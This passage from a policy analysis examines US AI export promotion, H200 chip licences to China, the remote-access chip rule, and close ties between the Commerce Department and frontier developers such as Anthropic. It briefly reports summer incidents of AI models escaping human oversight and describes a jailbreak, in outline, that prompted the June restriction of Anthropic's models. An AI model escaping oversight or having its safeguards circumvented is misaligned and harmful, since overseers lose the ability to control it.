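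Deliveries were probably much lower than approvals. Inquisitr reports that Nvidia earned $2.4 billion in a quarter from sales of H200 and related chips in China. At an assumed $30,000 each, that would be about 80,000 chips, less than a tenth of the number approved, though Nvidia may have sold more in other quarters. Industry analyst Patrick Moorhead attributed the limited sales to Beijing, which had held back permission to import the chips. If he is right, the low deliveries are little evidence of how carefully Washington reviewed the applications.

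Four of the buyers are on the Defense Department's list of companies with alleged links to the Chinese military:

| Buyer | Chips approved | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent and its subsidiaries | 150,000 | 17.0% |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | 8.5% |
| Baidu | 43,000 | 4.9% |
| BYD | 4,000 | 0.5% |
| All other companies | 607,868 | 69.1% |

Chris McGuire, a former US official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thought these figures showed that Commerce "just took Nvidia's word for it". He wrote on X that there was "simply no way" it had carried out a serious review (quoted in Raw Story's *'Simply no way'*, 2026). He pointed out that more than 30 percent of the chips were for listed companies, and that the risk of diversion was rated "low" in every application.

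The share for listed companies is good evidence for his criticism, although being on the list doesn't by itself stop a company from buying American chips, and some of the buyers joined it only after BIS had approved their licences. But Tencent had been on the list since January 2025, so at most 122,000 of the 272,000 chips were approved for companies that weren't yet on it.

The "low" ratings are weaker evidence, because an exporter has an incentive to describe its own sale as safe and officials may have reached a different view. Brian Mast, the committee's Republican chairman, was concerned that Nvidia's applications had named two firms, Maginfra and New Matrix, that he suspected were fronts for smuggling. He referred to BIS approval of sales to them only as a possibility.

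McGuire's most serious point was that Commerce had approved some H200 licences over objections from State, Energy and Defense. He cited a report by Jing Yang in The Information. McGuire said that the law requires at least three of the four departments to support a licence, but that Commerce argued this process didn't apply to the H200. If his account is correct, these licences were approved without the main safeguard against a department that favours sales.

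BIS replied that its decisions involve "consultation among multiple U.S. Government agencies". That doesn't answer McGuire, because Commerce could consult three departments and then overrule them all. BIS also defended its openness with Congress and pointed to a January 2026 rule that gave H200 exporters case-by-case review, instead of a presumption of denial, if they met extra security requirements. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that "the proper chip restrictions are in place".

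Nvidia said its shipments were legal, the review had taken more than half a year, and it had since stopped sending H200s to China. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at Bernstein, thought the process had worked because BIS had approved only about one chip in four. But that ratio is a poor measure of scrutiny, because a company that expects cuts can request four times as many chips as it needs, and the ratio doesn't show whether officials chose the safest buyers.

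The government also had a financial interest in these sales. In December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200s to approved Chinese customers on the condition that the United States receive 25 percent of the sales. Refusing a $1 billion order would therefore cost the government $250 million. The exports program's notice gives the government no similar share, so the China licences may be a poor guide to how BIS will treat the export of a hospital system to an ally.

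### The November chip rule

Commerce tightened its chip controls on 16 November, the same day it designated the 33 packages. BIS filed a rule to stop Chinese companies from renting abroad the computing power they couldn't legally import as chips. On 12 November, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* had suggested that the rule could help Commerce answer criticism of its export controls.

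The rule requires a licence to export chips anywhere in the world if the exporter knows they are for a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies based in China, or in other countries under a US arms embargo. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a note by the law firm Morrison Foerster, gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's top speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. An H200 can do about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800, and about 760 H200s reach the threshold. BIS had approved almost 200 times as many chips for Tencent.

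Companies can't avoid the threshold by splitting the chips between buildings, because data centres that work together over a network count as one. The rule also covers later changes of use, so a data centre that buys chips for local hospitals and then rents them to a Chinese developer could need a licence it didn't need before. Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

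The same rule also requires licences for Malaysia, Brazil and three other countries, but exempts American-based companies. Lutnick had found a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion in those countries, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026).

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and told BIS to issue it. Bessent had publicly complained about Commerce's delay in restricting sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for possibly diverting Nvidia chips to China. Both suggest that officials elsewhere in the administration thought Commerce was too slow to restrict sales, which fits the critics' account better than Commerce's.

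The coverage often linked chip policy to Nvidia's leadership crisis, because Jensen Huang's resignation drew attention to the company's business with Megaspeed. Huang has since returned as chief executive and testified to two House committees behind closed doors in early December, according to CBS News' *Howard Lutnick to testify about Nvidia before Senate committee* (2026).

### Promoting and restricting at the same time

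The administration presents promoting and restricting technology exports as one policy. When BIS announced the rule, it said it was committed to "promoting the global adoption of American technology for legitimate commercial purposes" while protecting national security. This is coherent if the aim is to have allies build on American technology and to keep the best of it from China. Reliable controls also make wide sales safer, because each sale is less likely to supply a Chinese developer through a third country.

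The new rule formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era plan for licensing chip exports worldwide, which the Trump administration had already stopped enforcing. The new rule also exempts American-based companies, which encourages foreign customers to use American data-centre operators.

The two aims conflict when a promising customer is also a diversion risk. American and Chinese suppliers compete in Malaysia, so it is a natural place to promote American packages. But a consortium now needs a licence to sell advanced chips to a Malaysian ministry, and the ministry may not want to wait. This makes priority for designated packages more valuable, because it shortens a delay that the government has just introduced. An American exporter outside the program needs the same licence but doesn't get priority.

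A buyer may also have Chinese customers it doesn't want to lose. Suppose a data-centre company in Chile rents the equivalent of 1,000 H200s to a Chinese firm and wants more American chips. It could cut that contract to about 750, or its supplier could apply for a licence. It could instead buy from Huawei, which would have no reason to object to Chinese customers. Under strict controls, American companies could therefore lose the kind of sale that the exports program is meant to win.

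The H200 sales conflict with the program more directly. Alibaba sells cloud computing and AI services abroad, so American chips could help it compete with the packages that American diplomats are promoting. Defenders of the sales usually argue that they keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology and take business from Huawei. That may be true, but it is hard to argue both that Chinese AI is a threat in foreign markets and that Chinese developers should have 879,868 more American chips.

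### Chip bills in Congress

Congress may soon take some of these decisions away from Commerce. House Speaker Mike Johnson said on 12 November that agreement was growing on limiting chip exports to China. The Korea Times' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) reported that lawmakers were pressing for at least four bills. The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress more power over exports of advanced AI chips, and the Chip Security Act would require companies to track these chips to prevent smuggling.

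On 3 December, Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach three of the bills to the annual defence bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval supporters needed. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the measures have a good chance of becoming law. Neither chamber had held its final vote by 4 December.

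The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China for at least 18 months. Nvidia already can't sell those chips there, so the Act would mainly stop the administration from allowing those sales. The H200 is a generation older and appears to fall outside the ban. If so, BIS could still approve the kind of sales McGuire criticised.

These bills are aimed at China, but chip tracking could also affect the exports program. If officials could check that exported chips were still in a Brazilian hospital's data centre, they would have less reason to refuse or delay the licence. But the hospital might be less willing to buy hardware that reports its location to an American company.

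Lutnick is due to testify under oath to the Senate Banking Committee on 17 December, according to EconoTimes' *Lutnick Testimony Broadens Scrutiny of Nvidia’s China-Related Chip Risks* (2026). Senators could usefully ask him whether State, Defense and Energy will be able to block a licence for a package he has designated.

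## Close ties between government and frontier AI developers

The Commerce Department promotes AI packages and licenses exports, but it also tests frontier models for dangerous abilities. In June 2026 it barred foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models, five months before it listed the company as a partner in two packages. These close ties raise three concerns. Officials might be lenient with companies they have promoted, or they might gain too much power over companies that need their favour. Official backing might also speed up a race with China and reduce caution. So far, the evidence is strongest for the concern about officials' power over companies.

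### What safety groups have said

No AI safety organisation is known to have responded to the Journal's report or the November list, though a short post could have been missed. It is unclear whether METR (which evaluates frontier models), the AI Now Institute or the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz has commented. Several organisations stated their general views in September, two months before the Journal's story.

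The Future of Life Institute, Encode AI and Public Citizen were among the groups that signed a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). They asked for a law under which the government, not AI companies, would set binding safety standards. They also wanted mandatory audits by independent evaluators and freedom for states to pass stricter laws. They were reacting to incidents over the summer in which AI models had escaped human oversight.

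Two days earlier, the digital rights group Fight for the Future had also called for strict regulation in *don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026). Its director, Evan Greer, said the industry couldn't be trusted to regulate itself. More than two dozen groups from the left and right had meanwhile asked the White House to publish its voluntary AI security framework, according to Gold's *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (2026).

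These groups thought companies had too much freedom, and most wanted the government to do more. None complained that officials and developers were too close.

The binding standards demanded in the Senate letter would still affect ties between government and AI developers, because officials would have less room to excuse companies they had promoted or threaten ones they disliked. But the signatories didn't say which agency should enforce the standards. If Congress gave that job to Commerce, the commerce secretary would be responsible for both selling American AI and policing it.

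### Who does what at Commerce

Three parts of the department deal with AI developers:

| Job | Office | Main power |
|---|---|---|
| Promotion | International Trade Administration | Presents designated packages to foreign buyers |
| Export control | Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) | Grants, refuses or requires licences |
| Model testing | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | Tests models that developers agree to submit |

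CAISSI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the department's measurement and standards agency. CAISSI was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until the administration replaced "AI" with "SI".

The centre signed its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in 2024. On 5 May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. It had also renegotiated its earlier agreements to reflect instructions from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and the administration's AI Action Plan.

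Developers often give the centre versions of a model with weaker safeguards, or none. This lets testers measure what the model can do, as well as how reliably it refuses. A model that normally refuses to help make a biological weapon may still be able to explain how, which becomes dangerous if someone finds a way round the refusal.

These agreements support the argument that close ties make the government better informed. Without access to an unreleased model, officials would have to rely on the developer's account of it. But the agreements are voluntary, so a developer can refuse a test. The centre also has no power to stop a release, so another part of the government would have to act if its testers found something alarming.

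The offices have separate heads and staff. William Kimmitt runs the International Trade Administration, Jeffrey Kessler runs BIS, and Chris Fall was the testing centre's director in May. The separation helps in everyday work, because a scientist who tests a model on chemistry has no sales target to meet. It helps less when a decision is important enough to reach Lutnick, who oversees testing, promotion and licensing.

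The testing centre also has conflicting duties. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its mission includes testing American models for national security risks, opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, and helping to ensure US "dominance" of international standards. If Brazil decided to require safety tests for any model used in its hospitals, the centre might advise American developers on how to run those tests while arguing that Brazil shouldn't require them.

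### No model safety test for designation

A package can win designation without any test of how its AI model behaves. In its April notice, the International Trade Administration asked about cybersecurity and gave NIST's Cybersecurity Framework as an example of a suitable standard. It did not ask for an evaluation by NIST's testing centre or name the centre among the bodies it would consult.

Cybersecurity standards mostly cover protecting a system from attackers. A hospital package might do well on this part of the review by encrypting patients' records, checking who logs in and monitoring for intruders. These measures would not show whether the model would help a user plan a chemical attack, or whether an AI agent would ignore its instructions.

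Commerce could have considered such questions anyway. Its national-security review covers "other risk-mitigation considerations", a phrase broad enough to include a model's test results. Officials could also refuse to promote a developer that wouldn't submit its models for testing.

Supporters of close ties could therefore argue that designation gives the government a new way to demand caution. A testing condition would add little work for the largest developers, since they already have agreements with the centre. But there is no public evidence that Commerce imposed one in the first round. An unwritten condition is also easy to drop when a sale is at stake. The notice contains no procedure for removing a package from the menu if its model later fails a test.

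Even a compulsory test would meet only some of the safety groups' demands. The centre concentrates on what it calls "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The signatories of the September letter were at least as worried about models that act outside human control.

### The June restrictions on Anthropic's models

On 12 June 2026, the government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, its two most capable models. The order gave no details of the national-security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the order also covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's non-citizen employees. This is probably because export-control law can treat sharing technology with a foreigner inside the country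 as an export.

Anthropic presumably had no quick way to check every user's nationality. It shut off both models for all customers, Americans included.

The order reportedly followed a warning from Amazon about a jailbreak (a way to get around a model's safeguards). According to the risk-analysis firm RANE (2026), the White House was worried that China could gain access to Mythos 5. Anthropic believed the jailbreak affected Fable 5.

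Anthropic argued that the problem was minor. The jailbreak consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, whereas a "universal" jailbreak would unlock a wide range of a model's hacking abilities. In the demonstration Anthropic saw, the model found a few simple, known flaws, and the company said other public models could find them too. It added that no AI company could yet prevent every jailbreak, so applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases.

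Anthropic had an interest in saying this, but its claims were specific enough for experts to check, while the government's letter contained no technical argument. The company also said that the US government had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch. If so, officials' familiarity with the model did not prevent a sudden dispute over its safety.

The government restored access in stages. Zimmermann (2026) reported in *US releases Anthropic's Mythos to companies after block* that the government let some American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 on 26 June, and that Lutnick said he had "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place". Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that Commerce lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June after a review.

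Anthropic had to make commitments in return. The German broadcaster DW described a letter in which Lutnick said the company had agreed to:

- look for security risks and deal with them;
- cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models;
- report malicious activity to the government.

Lutnick said Commerce could bring the restrictions back if Anthropic broke these commitments or if circumstances changed. By the next day the models were available worldwide again. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called this "a fragile truce".

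### Going easy on companies the government promotes

Even an honest official might treat a promoted company gently. Suppose US ambassadors have recommended a package to ten governments, and testers then find that its model can help users attack power grids. Restricting the model would embarrass the department, as refusing a chip licence would. Lutnick might therefore ask for another month of tests, when he would have acted at once against a company the government hadn't endorsed.

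If this were happening, Commerce would respond more slowly or mildly to a designated developer than to another company with the same problem. Testers might also complain that their superiors had ignored or softened their warnings. No such case has become public, but there has been little time for one.

Outsiders might not notice a problem with NIST's evaluations of AI models, because when the agency announced that it had completed more than 40, it didn't give the results. Some secrecy is reasonable, because developers would be less willing to hand over unreleased models if their rivals could read the findings. However, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has announced an assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. If the center regularly published the faults of Chinese models and kept those of American ones private, foreign buyers would get a misleading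 comparison.

The June restrictions are good evidence that Commerce was not simply protecting American sales. The department was accepting applications to the exports program at the time, and the order damaged the program's main selling point. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's head of technology policy, called the cutoff "another wake-up call" for Europe, according to a Brookings article by a former acting commerce secretary. The former secretary also counted 46 countries that were already putting public money into their own AI projects.

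But Commerce issued the June order before it had designated anything. A similar order today would disrupt Anthropic's sales and two packages that American diplomats are promoting. Officials were willing to restrict a leading developer in June, but they might be less willing after endorsing it.

Chip exports provide mixed evidence. Chris McGuire's criticism of the H200 licences, reported by Raw Story, suggests that Commerce can be lenient when a large company wants to sell. In July the department also let the United Arab Emirates' government and certain companies receive advanced chips without licences, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *News and Updates* (2026). But the bureau tightened its rules on data centres abroad on the same day as the designations. None of these decisions depended on whether a company was on the list, so they are better evidence of the department's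 general habits than of the effect of designation.

A common-sense reply to the concern is that most of the 19 lead companies on the list almost certainly don't build frontier models, since the United States has fewer than ten frontier developers. AMD, Palo Alto Networks and Snowflake are more typical of the list than OpenAI.

The reply only partly addresses the concern, because every package must include an AI model. A package led by a cybersecurity company could depend on a model from OpenAI or Anthropic, and restricting that model would disrupt the package as much as one led by the developer itself. Officials could therefore have a reason to protect a few developers even if those developers led none of the packages.

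### Power over companies that need favours

A developer that sells abroad may want export licences, introductions to ministers and a quick end to any safety dispute. Officials who control all of these could ask for things the law doesn't require. A company might change a product, drop a lawsuit or stop criticising the administration, without anyone making an explicit threat.

Signs of this would include vague orders, conditions with no clear connection to the original problem, and companies changing their public positions after a dispute. The June restrictions were vague. Anthropic lost its foreign customers overnight and, by its own account, had to work out from conversations what it had done wrong.

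The conditions for lifting the restrictions are harder to criticise. A safety regulator might require every developer to look for security risks and report malicious users, and groups that want stricter rules could reasonably welcome these conditions. The commitment on future models goes beyond the order, which covered only two existing models. When Anthropic next disagrees with officials about a release, it will know that Lutnick can threaten to cut off its foreign sales again.

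Anthropic criticized the process, saying the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a process set by law that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Export controls, by contrast, let officials act immediately with little explanation. Anthropic's position is closer to the safety groups' than one might expect from a company that had just lost access to its customers, since both want the government to have binding powers.

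The dispute does not appear to have silenced Anthropic. The company published its objections on the day of the order. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was among the industry leaders who agreed in September that AI development needed to slow down. Their position is awkward for an administration trying to sell American AI as fast as it can. Still, statements that companies decided not to make would leave no trace, and a smaller developer might have been easier to intimidate.

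A company with good contacts in Washington could also be tempted to exaggerate a rival's security problems. If the reports are right, a warning from Amazon, which develops its own models, led the government to shut down Anthropic's best products. Amazon may simply have been acting responsibly, since anyone who finds a dangerous flaw should report it. It also had something to lose, having invested billions of dollars in Anthropic. A published standard for what counts as a dangerous jailbreak would make it harder to exaggerate such problems.

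The exports program adds only a little to the government's power. *Comments to International Trade Administration Regarding the American AI Exports Program* (December 2025), from the think tank ITIF, warned Commerce not to turn the program into a gatekeeper for AI exports, noting that Amazon's cloud business, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI had already launched large projects abroad without the program. Commerce seems to have avoided this problem by leaving companies free to export without joining.

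Suppose a developer earns $10 billion a year abroad, and designation brings it another $200 million. Commerce could put the $200 million at risk by threatening to withdraw its help. It could put the whole $10.2 billion at risk, about fifty times as much, with an order like the one in June, which it could issue whether or not the developer had joined the program. People worried about political pressure on AI companies should therefore pay more attention to export-control law than to the list.

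### Government shareholdings

Both of these concerns would become more serious if the government owned shares in a developer. Discussion of government ownership extended to frontier developers in June, when a video published with Zimmermann's article featured a proposal by Bernie Sanders, a left-wing senator, for the government to take half of Anthropic and OpenAI. The administration did not make this proposal, and designation does not involve transferring shares.

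The administration has sought equity stakes elsewhere, however. At the end of July, Commerce planned to require seven technology companies to give up equity in return for federal funding, according to *Commerce Dept to demand equity from 7 tech companies* (Nitzberg, 2026). Consortia in the exports program can also request equity investment, so a package could eventually lead to a government stake, even though designation alone doesn't.

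A stake would give the government a direct financial reason to be lenient. Suppose it owned 10 percent of a developer worth $500 billion. If a safety restriction reduced the company's value by 4 percent, the government's shares would lose $2 billion. Officials might still impose the restriction, but they and members of Congress would know what it cost the Treasury.

The government would also gain influence. A large shareholder can usually vote on directors and press executives privately. That influence might help if officials wanted a company to spend more on safety, but it might do harm if they wanted the company to release a model before it was ready.

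Safety advocates could support shareholdings if they thought public ownership would restrain profit-seeking companies. For that to work, the officials managing the shares would have to care more about safety than about returns or market share. An independent regulator with no shares would be a simpler way to get the same restraint, because nobody would have to wonder whether it had put returns ahead of safety.

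### Racing China

The plan is meant to win customers from Chinese suppliers, which could make American developers less careful. For example, a ministry might be due to choose between an American package and a Chinese one on 1 March, when the American developer doesn't expect to finish testing its new model until April. The developer would already be under commercial pressure to hurry, and an ambassador's involvement and the contest between the two countries would add to that pressure. The department promoting the sale would also be responsible for government testing.

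This wouldn't happen in every sale, because a buyer rarely needs a newly released model. The developer could offer an older one that testers had already examined, and a hospital would probably prefer it. The program is therefore more likely to speed up sales of existing models than development of new ones.

Extra sales pay for research, but the sums may be small. If the program adds $1 billion a year to a developer's $50 billion in annual revenue, that is an increase of 2 percent. This is unlikely to change how fast the developer builds its next model, because investors are already supplying the industry with enormous amounts of money.

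The political effect could be larger. Officials who measure success by America's share of the world market may come to see every safety delay as helping China. Signs of this would be shorter tests before important sales, or officials citing Chinese competition when they rejected a safety rule. The testing centre's duty to oppose burdensome foreign regulation is a mild example of the same attitude, though it isn't evidence that anyone has shortened a test. The June restrictions are evidence against the concern, because officials accepted a delay when they believed there was a security risk. But they acted partly because they feared helping China, so the episode doesn't show how they would treat a risk unrelated to China.

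In September, OpenAI's Sam Altman joined Amodei in saying that development should slow down. Each company might be willing to slow down only if its rivals did too, and a government could help by imposing the same limit on all of them. An administration that has promised foreign buyers the world's best AI has a plausible reason not to impose such a limit, particularly if it doubts that Chinese developers would stop. But the November designations aren't evidence that the administration rejected a slowdown, because companies had applied by the end of June and a developer can sell its current models while taking longer over the next one.

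Fight for the Future was suspicious of the executives' motives but thought their warnings deserved to be taken seriously. This seems sensible, since large companies might like a pause that protected their lead, but their products could still be unsafe.

Some supporters think export promotion could make competition with China less dangerous. In *Making American AI Export Promotion Work*, the AI policy writer Leicht argued that the earlier program could let the United States secure its position through trade and "spheres of influence instead of military conflict". If many countries depended on American technology, the US government might feel less need to confront China over AI. Countries that couldn't build frontier models would also get to use them.

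This is a reasonable argument about the risk of war, but a weaker response to worries about unsafe models. Leicht wants the United States to win customers while China is still increasing its production, so his strategy depends on moving quickly. It also works only while American products remain good enough to keep those customers, which gives developers a lasting reason to stay ahead.

Commerce could reduce the conflict by requiring developers to complete the testing centre's evaluation of a new model before adding it to a designated package. A developer facing a March deadline could then offer its older, tested model without worrying that another designated consortium would win with an untested one. The Chinese supplier wouldn't be bound by the rule, so Commerce would occasionally have to accept losing a sale.
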